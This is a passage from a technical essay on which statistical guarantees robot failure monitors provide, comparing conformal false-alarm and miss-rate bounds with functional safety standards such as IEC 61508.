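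Conversely, a correct prediction does not guarantee safety. In Cao and Bansal's filter, even when the true state lies within the radius, the safety network may rate it as safer than it is, the search may miss the least safe state, or the safe policy may fail to recover. A proof of safety would have to cover each of these steps as well as the prediction.

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting harm itself. Its navigation method keeps a robot farther from some objects, such as people, than from others, such as sofas. A violation is a step on which the robot is too close to at least one object. The theorem limits the long-run average probability of a violation to α plus terms for delayed feedback and for dependence between steps. It assumes reliable obstacle detection and a planner that always keeps the distances the method sets. It also applies only once the robot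 knows the types of all nearby objects, so it doesn't cover the first encounter with a new kind of hazard.

Even a limit on violations can permit a collision in every run, just as the vehicles in Zhou and colleagues' work could spend 90% of their time in their zones without any of them arriving safely. Under a bound on whole runs, like the one Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove for planners that change with each update, every such run would count as a failure.

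Limiting the average loss per step limits the total harm from an attempt when that harm is the sum of small losses. When one bad step can cause all the harm, the largest loss must be limited too. A robot that drops a glass at step 40 of 300 has made an error on only 0.3% of steps, but the 260 good steps that follow don't undo the damage. ACI widens its safety margin only after an error. The wider margin can prevent a collision if the error was a near miss, but if the error was itself a collision, the margin can protect only against the next one.

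Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticize standard ACI for responding the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They count a prediction error that leads to a violation as 1 + βc errors, where c is the violation's cost, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters. With α = 0.1 and β = 9, a violation of the highest cost counts as ten errors, so in the long run such violations can occur on at most 1% of steps, provided the controller always finds an allowed action. They report lower average costs and fewer violations than with standard ACI in all their experiments.

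Their method still treats a catastrophe as a large but finite loss that later good steps can offset. Limiting the worst violations to one step in a million would require a β of about 100,000. With a step size of 0.05, one such violation would lower ACI's level by about 5,000, and recovery would take a million steps, or more than 18 hours at 15 steps per second. Throughout this recovery, which would begin only after the catastrophe, the controller would use its widest margin and might find no allowed action at all.

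### What the tests and averages can still offer

Defenders of adaptive filters can point out that a robot needs protection even where nobody can prove that it is safe. The filters often reduced failures under changed conditions, where a fixed threshold loses its guarantee. In 2,195 simulated searches for objects in scanned buildings, the share that ended because the robot came too close to something fell from 25.5% to 9.8% with Wang and colleagues' method, and the share that succeeded rose from 11.3% to 13.8%.

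Such results provide evidence about whole episodes, which the theorems do not, but only for the conditions tested. They also don't show that adaptation is always the safest choice. In the same test, keeping an equally wide distance from every obstacle led to a slightly lower violation rate (8.9%) but also a lower success rate (8.7%). Small tests can't establish a low failure rate. Even if a filter prevented failure in all 20 replays of one condition, its true failure rate in that condition could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

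A long-run average can be the right guarantee when losses do add up. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items from a conveyor belt, where a faster belt brings more items but causes more failed grasps. Their controller adjusted the speed to keep the average share of failed grasps at or below 5% over 2,000 rounds. It matched a controller that knew the best speed for that target in advance. If the only harm from a failed grasp is the time spent handling the item again, a bad hour followed by a good one loses as much time as two average hours.

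Delay and mild discomfort can work the same way, at least if the good and bad periods affect the same people. A hospital robot could meet an average delay target and still be late for the same patient every day. In their results, Cao and Bansal similarly distinguish failures, which are irreversible, from unfinished attempts, which leave the robot and its surroundings intact. An operator could therefore reasonably use ACI to hold unfinished attempts to 10%, counting each attempt as one round, but would need a different kind of limit for broken vases.

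## Which guarantee does a safety claim about a deployed robot need?

A bound on false alarms protects the robot's usefulness and its operators' trust in the monitor, but it does not protect people. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so it meets the episode-level guarantee at every α and under every change of conditions, even if the robot breaks plates or hits the person beside it.

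Even so, papers often cite safety when they introduce the bound. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proposes stopping unpromising attempts early in safety-critical settings, so that the robot does less damage to itself and its surroundings. But it gives only the usual bound on false alarms in successful episodes. *Foresight* (2026), which scores the internal states of a world model, gives the same guarantee but describes it more plainly, as control of the false-positive rate.

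Safety engineers start by considering harm. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains that IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety in terms of risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

### Failures that come without warning

For a robot with a monitor, the probability that matters most for safety is a product:

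P(failure with no timely alarm) = P(failure) × P(no timely alarm, given failure).

The rate of failures without warning is the robot's failure rate, which depends on the policy and the task, multiplied by the share of failures the monitor doesn't catch in time. The false-alarm rate is not a factor in this product. Suppose the door-closing arm fails in 1,000 of 10,000 attempts. A monitor that catches 80% of failures in time leaves 200 without a warning, and one that never raises an alarm leaves all 1,000. Both can satisfy the same 5% bound on false alarms. Tightening that bound can make people less safe, because a lower α raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor catches fewer failures or catches them later.

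Feldman and colleagues prove that their warning system misses at most a chosen share ε of the flights that become unsafe. If a share b of all flights becomes unsafe, the probability of an unsafe flight without a warning is at most ε × b. For a robot that becomes unsafe in 10% of runs, a designer who wants that probability to be at most 1% needs ε = 10%. In one simulation, a quadcopter that did not know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its flights. With ε = 20%, the bound was 10.4%, or about five crashes without a warning in 50 flights. No such crashes occurred in 50 test flights with the warning system.

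The product weights all failures equally. A door left open and a crushed hand are both failures of the door-closing task, and a monitor that catches 95% of failures could miss every crushed hand if those made up less than 5% of failures. For a safety claim, someone has to decide which failures are dangerous and calibrate the monitor on those alone.

### Calibrating on failures

The rank argument also works for failures. Suppose we have n recorded failures of the arm and, for each one, the highest score up to the last step at which an alarm would still have helped. We set the threshold at the lowest of these n scores, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score reaches it. The monitor fails to catch a new failure in time only if that failure's highest score, measured the same way, is the lowest of all n + 1. If the failures are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 1/(n +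 1). A 5% bound on misses therefore needs at least 19 failures, the same minimum as for successes.

Luo and colleagues built warning systems this way. Each system predicts what will happen next, computes a safety score such as the distance to the nearest car, and compares it with the scores of past unsafe situations. To keep false alarms low, they recommend using about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate, which is 1.5 times the minimum. On real driving data with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and the system gave false warnings in well under 1% of safe situations.

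They also tested a network that predicts whether a robot hand will pick up a simulated object. With a 5% limit on missed failures, the system missed 5% and raised false alarms in 11% of good grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms in 4%. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, the limit on misses still held, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%.

So a miss-rate bound has its own trivial solution, which is to warn every time. Too few examples force the system toward it. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the order of the scores, and guarantees a miss rate of ε from n failures whatever their distribution, has a false-alarm rate of at least

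1 − (n + 1)ε.

With 19 failures and a 1% limit on misses, the monitor must stop at least 80% of good attempts. Improving the score cannot lower this figure.

Because the calibration uses only unsafe examples, the bound does not depend on how often danger occurs. A developer can deliberately collect dangerous scenes, and the bound still holds if failures become ten times as common in service. It does not cover new kinds of failure, so an arm whose recorded failures are all slipped grips has no guarantee for a cracked door handle.

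Checking repeatedly during an attempt makes a false alarm more likely, but it can only make a miss less likely. Feldman and colleagues end every recorded flight at the first state that a human observer judges unsafe, and calibrate the warning on those final states. A monitor that gives no warning during a flight also gives none at the final state, so the chance of it giving no warning at all is no greater than the chance of it giving none at that state.

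That proof allows the warning to come at the final state, when it may be too late. Feldman and colleagues suggest that observers stop flights early, for example when a collision looks imminent, or mark a state some steps before the failure. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) describe a method that wraps around an already trained policy and warns of failures a chosen time in advance. They prove that the rate of failures without such a warning stays below any limit the user sets, as long as calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

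For the door-closing arm, the lead time should be at least as long as the arm takes to stop. If stopping takes ten steps, each recorded failure should be ranked by its highest score up to ten steps before the failure. An attempt that fails at step 6 can't be flagged that early, because the alarm would have to come before the arm moves.

Longer lead times should bring more false alarms, since the early signs of a failure are fainter. Katz and colleagues train their wrapper to keep false alarms low, and it came close to the lowest possible rate in small problems where they could compute that rate. They also tested the wrapper on a simulated walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption, the rate of unannounced failures rose fairly gradually.

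### Targets for both errors

A monitor can trivially meet a limit on false alarms alone or on missed failures alone, so a useful monitor needs limits on both. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present VLA-TuG, a small network that reads a VLA's internal activations. The user sets two joint targets, a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum rate of early detection. A detection is early if the alarm comes no later than the failure time, which is when the mistake becomes apparent or a person would take over.

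They trained the network on failed episodes only up to the failure time, so that it would learn what precedes a failure instead of what a failure looks like. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the failure times from video at a cost of about one cent per failed episode, so the guarantee depends on the times Gemini marked. An alarm at the moment of failure counts as early, so an early alarm need not have any lead time in the sense of Katz and colleagues.

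The calibration method, Learn-then-Test, tries 181 thresholds. For each one, it counts the false alarms and early detections in the calibration set and accepts the threshold only if those counts would be very unlikely if the threshold missed either target. With probability at least 90% over the draw of the calibration set, every accepted threshold meets both targets. If no threshold passes, the method abstains, and the developer learns before deployment that the monitor cannot support the claim.

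Podolinsky and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks, in 14 runs that held out different tasks, combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills. For each of seven false-alarm targets, they report the highest detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs, so it may have abstained in up to half of them. The table shows five of the seven targets, with averages over the certified runs.

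| Target: false alarms / early detection | Runs certified | Seen tasks: false alarms / early detection | Unseen tasks: false alarms / early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / any | 0 of 14 | | |
| 15% / 15% | 7 of 14 | 5% / 39% | 10% / 27% |
| 20% / 35% | 7 of 14 | 10% / 58% | 16% / 37% |
| 30% / 45% | 7 of 14 | 15% / 68% | 25% / 51% |
| 50% / 65% | 10 of 14 | 31% / 85% | 59% / 78% |

On seen tasks, every certified run met both targets. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee does not apply, 40% to 86% of certified runs met the false-alarm target and 57% to 90% met the detection target, depending on the setting.

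The method certified nothing at 10% largely because the calibration sets held only 66 to 90 successes. It spreads its 10% risk of error over 40 separate searches, so each test has to pass at a level of 0.25%. With 66 successes, a threshold passes the 10% false-alarm test only if it raises no alarms. With 90, it may raise one. A 5% target would require at least 117 successes with no alarms. On the real arm, each run had only 12 to 14 calibration successes, too few to certify joint targets.

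The certified targets are modest safety evidence. At the most permissive setting, the operator must accept that the monitor may interrupt up to half of all good attempts and still miss up to 35% of failures. The actual rates were better, but a safety claim can use only the certified ones.

### Why a valid threshold misses its target in four runs out of ten

Podolinsky and colleagues compare their method with a constant conformal threshold set from the highest score in each successful episode. In their tests, the constant threshold never abstained, and on seen tasks it met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs. They describe such methods as giving "a false sense of safety".

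These figures are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which is marginal and limits only the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets. The averages were close to target: 9.3% for a 10% target, 19.2% for 20% and 28.6% for 30%. The share of runs that met the target is also about what a valid threshold should produce. With 80 calibration successes, 80 test successes and α = 10%, the threshold is the eighth-highest calibration peak. The measured false-alarm rate exceeds 10% when at least nine test episodes peak above that threshold, which happens exactly when at least nine of the 16 highest peaks among all 160 belong to test episodes. The probability of this is 40%, so a valid threshold meets its target in about 60% of runs. At this target, eight of the 14 observed runs (57%) did.

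*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reported the same pattern. Its conformal failure predictors met the bound on average, but many individual ones did not. The paper favors PAC-Bayes bounds because they hold for the designer's particular predictor with a chosen confidence, so the designer can make the share of predictors that violate the bound as small as desired.

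Extra confidence does not make the score better at separating failures from successes. When Podolinsky and colleagues aimed the ordinary conformal threshold at a 10% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 9.3% and it caught 53% of failures early. In the seven runs where it did not abstain, Learn-then-Test aimed at 20% had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and caught 58% early. The two methods had nearly the same results, although Learn-then-Test's false-alarm rate was well below its 20% target.

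That room also explains part of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks. On those tasks, the ordinary threshold met targets of 15% or more in at most 21% of runs, and its average false-alarm rate rose to 26% for a 15% target and 79% for a 50% target. These figures cover all 14 runs, including the difficult ones on which Learn-then-Test abstained. The paper's summary gives 21% as the best result of any baseline, but the time-varying band met the 15% target in 29% of runs. The summary also leaves out the 10% target, which the ordinary threshold met in 50% of runs and the band in 36%, while Learn-then-Test certified no runs.

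VLA-TuG is a modest improvement over earlier monitors. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of an episode would average 20%. On skills held out of training, VLA-TuG averaged 39% and the recurrent version of the *SAFE* monitor 30%. On new tasks that used familiar skills, both averaged 40%. On unseen tasks with a real arm, they averaged 26% and 25% respectively, so neither was much better than chance. VLA-TuG's network adds only 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

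VLA-TuG also names the likely kind of failure, which could help separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. For held-out skills, the true kind was among its three best guesses 56% of the time, averaged over kinds, compared with 39% for always naming the three most common kinds. Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which an alarm led to a correction that saved the attempt, but they did not measure how often this works.

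### How often is an alarm real?

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. That depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the monitor's error rates. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of attempts, and its monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor raises an alarm in 80 of the 100 failures and 90 of the 900 successes, so only 80 of the 170 alarms (47%) are real.

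In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(failure, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. With the same monitor, 86% of alarms are real for a robot that fails in 44% of attempts, and 7.5% for one that fails in 1%. As the policy improves, alarms become less credible even though the monitor has not changed.

A false-alarm bound alone gives no lower limit on this probability, because d could be zero and every alarm false. Joint targets do give a lower limit, and Podolinsky and colleagues obtain values between 58% and 71% by putting the certified targets into the formula. These limits held in every certified run on seen tasks, where 80% to 93% of alarms were real on average.

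These numbers depend on the robot's failure rate, which was about 58% of attempts. With both targets at 15%, d and f cancel, and the limit is the share of attempts that fail. Flipping a coin for each attempt would give an operator the same assurance. The best pair of targets, 20% and 35%, gives 71% for that robot but only 16% for one that fails in 10% of attempts.

Alarms that are mostly false become a safety problem when a person has to act on them. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, recommends that plants limit alarms to a number staff can act on and raise none for matters that don't deserve attention. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. If a monitor gives timely warning of 95% of dangerous failures and the operator handles 90% of those warnings correctly, 14.5% of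 dangerous failures still go unhandled, nearly three times the monitor's 5% miss rate. An automatic stop removes the operator's errors if stopping is safe.

### Four claims and what would support them

Companies and researchers can make quite different claims about the same monitor. The table gives wordings that the theorems could support, with the door-closing arm as the example.

| Claim | Guarantee it needs | Wording the guarantee supports |
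|---|---|---|
| "This task will rarely be interrupted" | Episode-level bound on false alarms, for this task and this threshold | "With 90% confidence, the monitor interrupts at most 5% of attempts that would have succeeded, with the doors, camera and policy used in calibration." |
| "The fleet's false stops stay near 5% this year" | Long-run average, counted in successful episodes | "Once each arm has completed 2,100 attempts that succeed or would have, 4% to 6% of them will have contained a false alarm, whatever the conditions, provided staff establish the true outcome of every stopped attempt." |
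| "Dangerous failures are caught in time" | Bound on missed failures, with a lead time | "With 90% confidence, the monitor warns at least one second ahead of at least 95% of dangerous failures like those recorded in calibration." |
| "No collision on this run" | None of these | "Under the tested conditions, the chance of a collision without a warning is at most 1 in 2,000 per run." |

For the claim about interruptions, the episode-level bound has several advantages. Calibration requires only successful episodes, which a working robot produces every day. If the threshold is the highest of their peaks, 45 independent successes are enough to support the claim as worded in the table. The bound applies from the first attempt after calibration. It is not sufficient for safety, but it may be necessary, because staff who lose patience with a monitor can switch it off.

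Only the long-run average guarantee still holds when conditions change in a way nobody foresaw. Lekeufack and colleagues stress that guarantees of this kind hold even for adversarial data. A fleet owner can also check the average against a log, which is impossible for a probability. If false stops cost only money, the average is the right guarantee to give. The wording in the table relies on the rule that updates the threshold only after successes, with a step size of 0.05 and a separate threshold for each arm. The weak point of that wording is the condition about stopped attempts, because an alarm normally prevents anyone from seeing how the attempt would have ended.

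One could instead apply the adaptive rule to missed failures, lowering the threshold after each miss and raising it slightly after each catch. The share of missed failures would then approach its target on any data. But the threshold falls only after a miss. With a 5% target, a step size of 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.64, a change that made failures look normal could cause 14 misses in a row before the threshold fell to zero. That might be tolerable for dropped parcels, but not for injuries, which later good performance cannot undo.

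Only a miss-rate bound can support the claim about dangerous failures, because no other guarantee here limits the share of failures that come without warning. The bound applies to each new failure and still holds if failures become more frequent. By the same calculation as for successes, the claim as worded in the table requires 45 independent examples of dangerous failures. If one run in 100 would end in a collision, collecting them takes about 4,500 runs, or a simulator whose collisions resemble real ones.

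No statistical guarantee can ensure that a particular run will be free of collisions. If a run has a 1% chance of ending in a collision and the monitor has a 5% chance of missing it, the chance of an unannounced collision is 1 in 2,000, and both input figures need evidence. At 100 runs a day, that is one unannounced collision every 20 days on average. To rule out collisions, a designer has to change what the robot can physically do. HSE similarly puts inherent safety and physical separation alongside protective electronics, and prefers simple measures to complex ones.

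### The targets of functional safety

Engineers who certify emergency stops and shut-off valves have long based their claims on missed dangers. IEC 61508 uses two measures, neither of which includes false alarms, and the choice between them depends on how often the system has to act. HSE explains that for a system needed no more than once a year, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when needed. For systems needed more often, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

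The same product as before gives the required probability. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces explanatory text from the standard's publisher, derives it from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazardous events. If danger arises once a year and one accident in 1,000 years is tolerable, the system may fail on one demand in 1,000.

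The standard sorts such systems into four safety integrity levels, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the reduction in risk for each. The last two columns of the table add how many recorded dangerous failures a conformal monitor would need for the highest miss rate each level allows.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Failures for a marginal bound | Failures for 90% confidence |
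|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 9 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 99 | 230 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 999 | 2,302 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 9,999 | 23,025 |

A 5% miss rate would fall within level 1. In the association's worked example, a pressure protection system with three sensors and two shut-off valves fails on 0.13% of demands. This rises to 0.34% when the calculation includes faults that affect several sensors at once and yearly tests that miss some defects. VLA-TuG's most permissive certified setting may leave 35% of failures unannounced, which is about 100 times as high.

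The hourly measure usually applies to a robot that works all day. Suppose the door-closing arm makes 20 attempts an hour and one attempt in 1,000 would injure someone if nothing intervened. That is 0.02 dangerous events per hour, or 175 in a year of continuous work. A monitor that misses 5% of them leaves 0.001 per hour, or about nine injuries a year. HSE does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 0.00001 per hour for a control system unless it is designed as safety-related. To reach even that rate, the monitor could miss only one dangerous event in 2,000, and a marginal bound at that level requires at least 1,999 recorded dangerous events. One arm would take more than eleven years to produce that many, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four days. But these events would be injuries, so the examples would have to come from simulation or tests with dummies, and they might not be exchangeable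 with real accidents.

Robot standards use the same kind of measure. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the revised standard for industrial robots no longer requires one particular fault-tolerant design if the probability of a dangerous failure per hour is low enough. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, notes that the 2025 version lists the safety functions of a robot application and sets a required level for each, whereas the old version set a single level for all of them.

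A low miss rate would not be enough for certification, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for fault tolerance, software development and testing. HSE asks that a protective system be sufficiently independent of the control system it guards. The monitors in *SAFE* and VLA-TuG read the activations of the policy they monitor. If a dirty lens or an unfamiliar object distorts those activations, that distortion can cause both a dangerous action and a missed alarm.

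A monitor with a miss rate of 20% can still be useful in this scheme. HSE says that alarm systems are not normally safety-related, but that they help operators reduce the demands on the systems that are. If the door-closing arm's monitor catches 80% of dangerous failures in time and the arm then stops, the demands on the arm's certified protection, such as a force limit, fall from 175 a year to 35. The safety claim would rest on the force limit, and the monitor would need a false-alarm rate low enough that the robot's owner keeps it running.
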